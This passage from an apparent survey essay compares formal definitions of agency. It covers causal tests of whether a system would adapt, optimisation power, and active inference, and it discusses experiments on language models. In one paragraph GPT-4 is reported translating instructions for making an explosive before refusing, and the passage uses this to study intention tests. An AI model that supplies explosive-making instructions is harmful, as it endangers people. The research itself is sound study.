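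In other cases, an observer can rule out at least one action in the new situation, and Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when this is possible. Loosely, the condition is easier to satisfy when the new circumstances were already common in training. If most patients had had that blood pressure anyway, an observer could learn a good deal from their records about what the system would do. Prediction is harder for an observer who doesn't know the system's utility, or whether it has one.

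Before training, a developer with a simulated environment could apply either measure to the best policy in that environment instead of the trained system's policy. Orseau and colleagues similarly suggest using their measure to help design environments in which systems can thrive as agents rather than perform device-like tasks. If simple reactions are enough to earn full reward in a planned environment, training there gives a system little need to pursue a goal. A high score for the best policy would show that the environment rewards agent-like behaviour, but training might still produce a very different policy.

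## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the frozen cart always drives right, and a mechanic swaps its motor wires so that "right" moves it left. The cart doesn't meet the criterion, because it keeps choosing "right" and rolls away from the dock. A driver who wanted to reach the dock and knew about the swap would start choosing "left".

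The idea develops Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A mouse can be an agent even if it makes only a single choice between left and right.

The definition also helps safety researchers check causal influence diagrams, which they use to look for risks in a training set-up before they train an agent. Someone has to decide which variables in a diagram are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing by experiment whether the diagram is accurate.

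### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Unlike the mouse in the previous section, this one can't see the cheese before it moves.

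Three variables describe a trial: the mouse's choice $D$, its new position $X$, and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second, so the graph here is $D \to X \to U$. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, rather than just observing it. Seeing the mouse in the right-hand square is evidence that it chose to go right, unless someone picked it up and put it there.

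Write $p$ for the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose to go, and $q$ for the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, this is $0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$. Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. In general, the advantage of right over left is

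$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it, and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

| $p$ (goes where it chose) | $q$ (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
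| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it aims for, so it should aim away from the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows how the ice behaves will do this, but one that runs right out of habit won't.

The size of the change matters. Lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.6 reduces the mouse's chance of getting the cheese to 0.58, but going right is still its best move. An experimenter who tried only small changes would see no change in the mouse's behaviour and might wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

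### Changes that the mouse can learn about

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by adding a mechanism variable for each ordinary, or object-level, variable. A mechanism variable, marked with a tilde, determines how its object-level variable depends on its causes. The iciness $\tilde{X}$ sets $p$, the cheese distribution $\tilde{U}$ sets $q$, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy. The resulting graph, called a mechanised causal graph, can contain arrows between mechanisms. Here, arrows run from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ because the iciness and the cheese distribution both affect which policy the mouse adopts.

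Repeated trials illustrate the difference between object-level and mechanism variables. Putting the mouse in the right-hand square on one trial, after it has finished learning, is an intervention on an object-level variable, whereas making the floor more slippery on every trial is an intervention on a mechanism variable, and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change and adapt. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by watching many trials after the learning has settled down, though measuring it exactly would take infinitely many.

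The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ summarises learning from experience, though it may look backwards because the mouse moves before it finds out about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain the arrow with an algorithm that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward. The levers' payout rule affects the reward in round 1, and that reward affects the algorithm's policy in round 2. Removing the lever and reward of round 1 from the graph leaves an arrow from the payout rule to the later policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph in which the payout rule affects the policy.

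### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse adapts to both the iciness and the cheese distribution, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of adaptation with another experiment, in which they cut a variable off from its usual causes and let the mouse learn about the change.

Suppose someone now hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so the mouse stops adapting to the iciness. The arrow from the cheese distribution can't disappear in this way, because $U$ is the last variable in the graph and has no effects to cut.

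Kenton and colleagues call an arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ terminal if it meets two conditions. First, the mechanism $\tilde{V}$ must still respond to $\tilde{W}$ when $W$ no longer affects anything else, which shows that $W$ matters for its own sake. Second, $\tilde{V}$ must stop responding to $\tilde{W}$ when $V$ no longer affects anything, which shows that it responded because of what $V$ brings about.

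| Arrow | If the cause's variable has no further effects | If the mouse's choice has no effects | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese distribution → policy | Mouse still adapts | Mouse stops adapting | Yes |
| Iciness → policy | Mouse stops adapting | Mouse stops adapting | No |

The condition about $V$ excludes dependencies that have nothing to do with goals. Suppose that whoever puts the cheese on the left also tends to spill water on the floor. The iciness then depends on where the cheese usually is. But the spills would continue even if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, so the arrow isn't terminal and the dependence isn't evidence that the ice has a goal.

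### From experiments to agents

Two algorithms turn these ideas into a procedure. Algorithm 1 discovers the mechanised graph by varying one variable at a time. To find out whether $W$ directly affects $V$, the experimenter fixes all the other variables at some setting $y$, sets $W$ to two different values, and compares what happens to $V$. The graph gets an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if, for at least one choice of these values,

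$$P(V \mid \text{do}(Y = y, W = w)) \ne P(V \mid \text{do}(Y = y, W = w'))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the variable rather than observing it. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and therefore thirty ordered pairs to test. For example, varying the mouse's choice changes its position, so there is an arrow from $D$ to $X$. With the position fixed, varying the choice makes no difference to whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there is no arrow from $D$ to $U$. With the iciness fixed at $p = 0.75$, changing $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the policy from right to left, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The experimenter would miss this arrow by trying only $p = 0.5$, where every policy is equally good.

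Seven of the thirty pairs get an arrow. Two arrows connect the object-level variables, three connect the mechanisms to their own variables, and two point to the mouse's policy. Algorithm 1 then applies the two conditions above to each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For every terminal arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$, it labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. It labels all other variables chance variables. The only terminal arrow in the example runs from the cheese distribution to the policy, so the algorithm finds one agent, whose decision is which way to move and whose utility is getting the cheese. In a system where $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and no mechanism responds to any other, it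 finds no agents.

In a discussion of the paper, which appears with Kenton and colleagues' summary, Zachary Kenton estimated that the work needed to discover the graph grows with the square of the number of variables. That seems right for the number of pairs, but each pair may need tests at many settings of all the other variables, and the number of settings can grow exponentially.

The procedure also takes the list of variables as given, as stated in the abstract of the later journal version, republished in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton et al., 2024). An experimenter who left the cheese off the list would identify the mouse's position as its utility.

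### When the procedure is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. Two variables are connected here if a decision affects a utility of the same agent without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each group contains at least one decision and one utility.
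2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally given what the others do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, according to a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn about it.

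The proof uses most of these conditions. For any decision and a utility that it affects, the experimenter sets the mechanisms along the path between them so that the utility copies the decision, 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. An optimal agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the copying, the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow into its policy. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies become equally good, and the fixed order of preference keeps the agent from switching arbitrarily.

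Two of the assumptions seem especially demanding. Real systems rarely act optimally after every possible change, and the theorem doesn't establish how often the procedure goes wrong when they don't. The proof uses the fourth assumption directly to show that the procedure never classifies an ordinary variable as a decision. So the theorem can't rule out the possibility that a non-agent would also act differently if its actions had different effects.

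Kenton and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee, under which the procedure will find a decision but may also find false ones. This guarantee requires that the list of variables include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, that this variable matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and that the experimenter be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to.

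### Shared goals and deterrence

The assumption about connected groups rules out some ordinary situations. One is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same utility but only the human knows the human's preferences. The robot watches the human and tries to help. Algorithm 1 finds the right mechanised graph, but the terminal arrows link both players' decisions to the same utility, so Algorithm 2 identifies only one agent. It would presumably do the same for a team of AI agents with a shared goal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each player remembers of its earlier decisions might distinguish such players, but leave this to future work.

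In the other situation, which Kenton and colleagues describe abstractly, the procedure misses an agent. The first player's decision affects only the second player's utility, while the second player's decision affects both players' utilities. Deterrence can have this structure. For example, a homeowner might decide each night whether to leave a fierce dog in the house. A burglar can't see whether the dog is there but knows the homeowner's habits. The homeowner cares only about whether the burglar breaks in, while the burglar also cares about whether the dog is there.

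A homeowner's policy of keeping a dog can deter a burglar who adapts to that policy, even though the dog makes no difference to whether the burglar comes on any one night. But Algorithm 1 fixes the burglar's policy while it tests the homeowner's, which removes the homeowner's only reason to keep a dog. It therefore finds no arrow into the homeowner's policy, and Algorithm 2 classifies the homeowner's decision as a chance variable, like the weather. This seems a serious gap, since influencing others by having a known policy is a sophisticated form of agency. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility in this way.

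### The process that created the system

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone isn't an agent under this definition, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

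Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The cart with the swapped wires keeps driving the wrong way because its policy is frozen. A cart trained after the swap would learn to choose "left". So the training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

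This is where the causal definition differs most from the predictive ones. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent, but under the causal definition it is like the thermostat. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably keep playing for more.

Roman Leventov objected, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary, that most readers think of agents as physical systems and that it is counterintuitive to treat a system combined with its creation process as an agent. People do often explain a device by its maker's purposes, but the objection matters to anyone who wants to know about a particular trained system. Once the creation process is included, the rock could be an agent too, if a plumber cut it to fit the pipe.

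The result is of limited use to a developer who has only a training design. The developer can often say in advance that the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but this is true of nearly every learning algorithm that works. A spam filter, for example, would sort mail differently if its training data had different labels. So when the criterion is applied to the training process, it can't distinguish a design that will produce a planner from one that will produce a table of reactions.

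### Systems that adapt by themselves

The obvious remedy is to require that a system adapt without being rebuilt. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, suggested this in the discussion accompanying Kenton and colleagues' summary, in reply to questions about a spinal reflex and about an ant that fights for its queen. He answered that evolution would have produced a different reflex under different conditions, so the reflex gets its agency from evolution, just as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably isn't quite one.

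Everitt called these thoughts half-developed. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, replaces the yes-or-no distinction with differences of degree. It uses Dennett's classification, which separates creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may adapt to cold by evolving thicker fur over thousands of generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat.

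The essay also suggests measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change compared with before, and how many changes it can handle. A system that adapts to many changes in its environment is robust, and one that adapts to many changes in its goal is general. These measures seem more informative than just labelling a system an agent, though the essay doesn't explain how to combine them.

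### Language models with fixed parameters

If a user tells a language model that two buttons have swapped effects, it can choose the other button in its next reply, even though its parameters, like the frozen cart's, usually stay fixed while people use it. In their essay, MacDermott and colleagues place language models on Dennett's highest level because people can teach them in a prompt and they learn much from humans during training.

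The formal definition doesn't settle whether a model counts as adapting when it acts differently after reading a different description of how the world works. Let $c$ be that description, which the model reads before anything else. The model as a whole is one fixed function $\pi(a \mid c, h)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ after the description $c$ and the later history $h$. If this function is treated as the policy, nothing adapts. But each description also gives a policy $\pi_c(a \mid h)$ for the task at hand, which can change when $c$ does.

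It seems better to look at whether the system's policy for the task changes. A person could also be described as a fixed function from everything they have ever experienced to what they do next, and this wouldn't show that people can't adapt. But this criterion also includes some very simple systems. For example, a cart's policy for the task changes if the cart has a warning light for swapped wires and a rule to reverse direction when the light is on. A language model differs from the cart in the range of new effects it can adapt to, since the cart can adapt only to the one change that its designer foresaw.

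Leventov's comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary point to a further difficulty. The formalism assumes that policies stay fixed during a trial, but people and other reflective agents can change theirs after a single event. An object-level variable then affects a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 stops with an error because it doesn't allow such an arrow. This would happen if a sentence in the middle of a conversation changed the model's policy for the rest of it. An experimenter can avoid the problem by putting the sentence at the start of every trial, which makes it part of the mechanism.

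In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) represent an adaptive system as a "policy oracle", a function that takes a change to the world and returns the policy the system would then follow. They use this function to define intention, saying that a system intends an outcome if it would act differently when that outcome was guaranteed anyway. They prove that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the system's beliefs and goals, provided the system is optimal after every change and switches policy only when this strictly increases its utility.

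The test has been tried on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, it was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user did, but kept trying when the user said "apple".

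A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general problem with experiments on language models, because the words that describe a change can affect a model in other ways.

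Foster's (2026) experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* controls for this better. Six models with fixed parameters played a game for imaginary money in which two players choose at the same time. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and earns more when the choices match, while the column player earns more when they don't. Foster set the row player's prize for a match on Top at two, four or eight times a base prize. Each decision took place in a fresh conversation, so a model could detect a change only from the description of the prizes. Foster also varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

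When the models reasoned before answering, all six responded to the size of their own prize. They chose Top about half the time with the smallest prize and in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies with the largest. They seem to have adapted to a change in the effects of their actions. Against an opponent who chose at random, Top would earn 4.5 times the base prize on average and Bottom 1.5 times.

But the models didn't behave like the ideal agents in the theorem. If each player responds optimally to the other, the row player should choose Top exactly half the time whatever the prize, because the column player will expect a larger prize to tempt the row player. In many of the replies Foster read, the models worked out this equilibrium and then settled on one action anyway. Human players make the same mistake. In an earlier version of the game, 96 percent of them chose Top. So a system can clearly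 respond to consequences while violating the theorem's assumption of optimal play.

With the smallest prize, the two actions are equally good for the row player. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other models did so almost every time. The average was one half only because Foster reversed the list. An experimenter who reordered the options when describing a new situation would therefore see the choice change even if the consequences hadn't. When Gemma 4 had to answer without reasoning first, with a base prize of $100, it still followed the order of the list after the prize for Top had doubled, and it moved strongly towards Top only at the largest prize.

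Other studies found similar changes in behaviour that the consequences did not justify. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same factor substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, even though this scaling leaves the best choice unchanged. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made 14 models' choices more self-interested, and those choices matched the game-theoretic equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often. So a change in a model's behaviour is good evidence of adaptation only if the experimenter has also tested changes in wording that don't affect the consequences.

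In all these experiments, the model was told the consequences of its actions. A stricter test is whether a system can discover them for itself. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a language model agent that keeps a set of rules about its environment, tests them and revises them. In one test, it had to open a locked door in a grid world in each of 40 episodes. The blue key worked for the first 20 and the green key afterwards, but the agent wasn't told about the switch. The red key, which matched the door, never worked. The agent solved most episodes before and after the switch. On fresh versions of the task it solved 69.6 percent, while a version that couldn't revise its rules solved 1.3 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting to the switch, because some tasks also had hidden requirements that were missing from the fixed rules from the start. But the agent's continued success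 after the switch is the kind of behaviour Everitt had in mind.

In this case the adaptation belongs to the language model together with its revisable rules. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) shows that a network that predicts the results of actions in simulated worlds can also do part of this adaptation without any change to its parameters. On unseen combinations of mechanisms, its accuracy rose from 31.6 percent with no examples to 69.3 percent with 256 examples in its context. It did less well with an unfamiliar kind of barrier, often predicting movement straight through it.

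*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) turns the causal definition into three requirements that a system can meet to different degrees. The system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper classes a thermostat as unable to adapt and language models as capable of "contextual" adaptation, which changes behaviour without changing parameters. It also says that a language model represents only correlations between prompts and responses. This now seems to underrate a language-model agent that tries several keys to find out which one works.

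A frozen language model can meet the informal definition for many changes in the effects of its actions, if it learns of them from its context, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. Whether it adapts to a given change can depend on whether it reasons first and on its tools and memory, so the verdict applies to a model in a particular set-up rather than to its parameters alone.

The training design partly shows, before training starts, whether a policy could adapt to a change in what its actions do. If the cart's policy will depend only on which cell it is in, it cannot detect swapped wires once it is frozen. If the policy will also have access to its earlier moves and their results, it could learn to notice the swap and reverse direction. Whether it does depends on what training rewards, and if the wires never change during training, the cart does not need this ability.

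## Agents as systems that steer the world towards few outcomes

The frozen cart that always drives right failed the causal criterion because it would still choose "right" after a mechanic swapped its wires. But as long as the wires are intact, it will almost certainly end up at the dock from any of the three cells. Several definitions are based on how few outcomes a system ends up in, compared with all those that were possible.

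### Optimisation power

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a system's preferences and the set $X$ of possible outcomes. The system reaches an outcome $x$. An observer counts the outcomes that the system would like at least as much and divides by the total, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm of that chance, in bits:

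$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{x' \in X : x' \succeq x\}|}{|X|}$$

Suppose a panel has ten switches, and a system's goal is to have as many of them up as possible. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings has all ten up, so a system that reaches that setting has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it gets only nine up, eleven settings are at least as good, and the score falls to $\log_2(1024/11) \approx 6.5$ bits.

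A single result doesn't distinguish skill from luck. If 1,024 people set the switches at random, on average one will score 10 bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a high score can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that none was at work, even though such a result is rare by chance.

The formula also takes the preferences as given. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses might be exactly what some mind wanted, and would then score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions. Stating what the system wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens, and no simpler statement may shorten it as much. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts the tosses just as well. These conditions make prediction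 the test of whether a system is an optimiser, much as in Dennett's account, and the number of bits then measures how powerful it is.

### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a whole physical system, including both whatever is acting and whatever it acts on. The system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't start from a system that has preferences.

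One example is a computer that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x = 1$ and repeatedly applies the rule

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

which moves the guess down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit. But this fits the essay's more general point that every basin has an edge.

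Developers train neural networks by a similar method, so a training run is often an optimising system with low error as its target, but the trained network needn't be an optimising system itself. For example, Flint classes a network that only identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimising system.

A capped bottle of water isn't an optimising system if such systems must recover from disturbance. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a counterexample because it might score highly on optimisation power, since it keeps water molecules in a small share of the places they could be. But a molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

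Optimising systems differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can survive, which Flint calls robustness. They also differ in retargetability, meaning whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few memory cells in a robot that moves a vase can make it take the vase somewhere else, whereas making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all its cells. Retargetability seems closer than robustness to what people mean by having a goal, since it suggests that something in the system specifies the target separately from the means of reaching it. A language model agent is highly retargetable, because changing one sentence in its instructions can make it pursue a different target.

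The main objection is that the definition doesn't identify which part of a system is the agent. Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there needn't be an answer to which part does the optimising, just as there needn't be one to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This reply is reasonable for the liver, but less helpful to a developer, who has to decide whether to change the model, its tools or the instructions that people give it.

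Another difficulty is deciding how to count configurations. A ball that settles at the bottom of a valley turns its energy of motion into heat, and by the second law of thermodynamics the number of microscopic arrangements open to a closed system doesn't shrink. The target set is therefore small only if the observer tracks the ball's position and ignores the heat. Yudkowsky likewise argues that optimisation is possible only because people's preferences give more weight to some variables than to their own waste heat.

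A review published with Flint's essay argues that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria and runaway global warming also move the world towards particular states, but the reviewer thinks they call for very different precautions from AI.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, applies optimisation power to policies instead of outcomes. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a program's intelligence relative to three things: a baseline distribution $\xi$ from which to draw rival policies, a prior $\zeta$ over the worlds the program might be in, and a loss function. Written with a utility function $U$ and ordinary probabilities, the measure is

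$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[U \mid \pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[U \mid \pi]\right]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $\pi$, $g$ is 10 bits. The measure uses expected utility across many possible worlds, so a single lucky result doesn't raise the score.

When the goal is unknown, Kosoy gives each candidate a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[U \mid \pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[U \mid \pi]\right]} = 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U) - K(U)}$$

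where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. A goal therefore gains a bit of support each time it halves the share of random policies that do as well, and loses one for each bit needed to describe it.

This example shows how the measure avoids the triviality problem. Suppose three carts each make 100 turns, left or right, and in the baseline a coin toss decides every turn. The first cart has faulty wiring that produces an arbitrary list of turns, the second takes the only route out of a known maze, and the third always turns right. The lengths of the goals below are illustrative.

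| Cart and candidate goal | $g$, coin-toss baseline | $K(U)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring: "make these 100 turns" | 100 | about 100 | about 0 |
| Maze: "get out" | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Always right: "turn right" | 100 | 5 | 95 |

The penalty cancels the faulty cart's made-up goal, just as Orseau and colleagues' penalty on long goals does. But the cart that always turns right gets the highest score, which is clearly wrong. This happens because the baseline uses coin tosses, which almost never produce 100 right turns, even though a short program can. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. "Always turn right" then comes up often, so $g$ drops to about 5 bits and the difference drops to about zero. The maze cart keeps its score, provided no short program finds the way out.

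Kosoy has also stated the idea directly in terms of description length. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are some $U$ and $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$K(\pi') \ge D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ penalises assuming a world that departs from a standard prior $\zeta_0$, which favours simple worlds. Kosoy includes it so that nobody can explain the faulty cart by assuming a world where every other route ends in disaster.

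Short planning programs are a problem here too, as they were in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. If such a program can find the way out of the maze, the maze cart scores low even though it plans. According to a comment on Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a related measure could also give some very agentic programs low scores, because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. One of Kosoy's versions addresses this by counting a policy's computing time and memory as well as its length, though the result may again depend on how these are weighted.

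Kosoy and Appel also try to do without a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Their theory scores a piece of source code and uses a hypothesis about physics to work out which computations the universe is running. As a result, the theory can only represent goals for which running more computations never makes things worse, so a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome. They acknowledge that people seem to have preferences that break this rule, and don't yet know whether to change the theory or accept the result.

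These scores are impractical to calculate for a large AI system. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, and estimating how many random policies match a capable one would take an enormous number of trials. A developer also needs a finished policy before calculating any of the scores.

### Active inference

Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, especially the work of Karl Friston. A living thing can survive in only a narrow range of conditions. For example, a person's body temperature has to stay near 37°C. The theory describes the organism as expecting to stay within this range and acting to fulfil that expectation, by shivering or putting on a coat when it is cold.

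Formally, the agent has beliefs $q(s)$ about hidden states of the world and a distribution $p(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o)] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)\big)\right]$$

A plan scores well if it leads to preferred observations or if it teaches the agent something about the hidden states.

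Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using this framework to classify AI systems. They require an agent's actions to be intentional (based on its beliefs and desires), rational (following from its model of the world) and explainable (traceable to those internal states). They measure the degree of agency by empowerment, which is the most information that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

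$$\max_{p(a)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

| Situation | Distinguishable results | Empowerment | Degree of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, since left and right look equally risky | 1 bit | intermediate |
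| In an arm | 1 | 0 bits | zero |
| After the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | high |

The calculation is correct, but it seems to measure the agent's situation more than its agency. One agent can pass through all three grades in two moves, and its score drops to zero when it gets the cheese. Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, an agent that understands the maze but moves at random scores as high as one that goes for the cheese. Wilson and colleagues consider counting only the actions that the agent's preferences leave open, but then an ideal cheese-seeker would always score zero. They also found that empowerment is at its maximum from the start in a standard version of the maze, where the agent observes its position separately.

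The triviality problem also arises here. According to Wilson and colleagues, an active inference agent always decides optimally given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from wrong beliefs or unusual preferences. An observer could therefore attribute to the faulty cart a strong preference for seeing itself make its 100 turns, and Wilson and colleagues propose no penalty for doing so.

They set their agent's beliefs by hand and didn't test a trained AI system. A developer who writes an explicit world model and preferences into a design could do the same calculation before building anything. With an ordinary neural network, the developer would first have to identify the trained network's beliefs.

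### A ball and a black hole

A ball rolling into a valley is a simple test of these definitions, because almost nobody thinks it is an agent. If the valley has 1,024 equal patches and the ball stops in the lowest, it scores 10 bits for the goal of being low. Yudkowsky's extra conditions exclude the ball, since we can predict the result from "it rolls downhill" without mentioning a goal. Kosoy's measure gives much the same answer if we treat the ball's motion as a policy, because a very short program would do equally well.

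The ball does meet Flint's definition, as Flint accepts. A fence would stop the ball, whereas a robot tasked with getting it to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball alone is a much weaker optimising system. It also isn't retargetable. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, similarly treats agents as a special type of optimisation process and says that agents, unlike the ball, are "trying" to change things. That distinction is right, but "trying" needs a definition. In *Defining optimization*, the group says that even optimising systems have no accepted formal definition, and that having one might not settle actual cases.

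A black hole is harder to exclude. It draws in matter from a wide region and packs it into a tiny one, and it still does so if someone moves the matter around. Measured by where the matter could have been, this is an enormous amount of optimisation. Yudkowsky says that talk of optimisation is most useful when observers can't predict the steps in between but can predict a narrow final result, which is true of turbulent gas once it is close enough to a black hole. He could reply that gravity explains the whole process, but that requires counting "it falls in" as a mechanical description even when nobody can calculate the fall.

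A reader raised the example of a black hole at the centre of a galaxy, and Flint agreed that it was an optimising system. Flint added that it didn't seem agentic, since it doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and that the definition wasn't yet a good account of agency. Requiring an agent to learn would exclude the black hole, because it does the same thing whatever universe it is in. Kosoy's measure should also give it a low score, because the law it follows is short compared with the variety of matter it pulls in.

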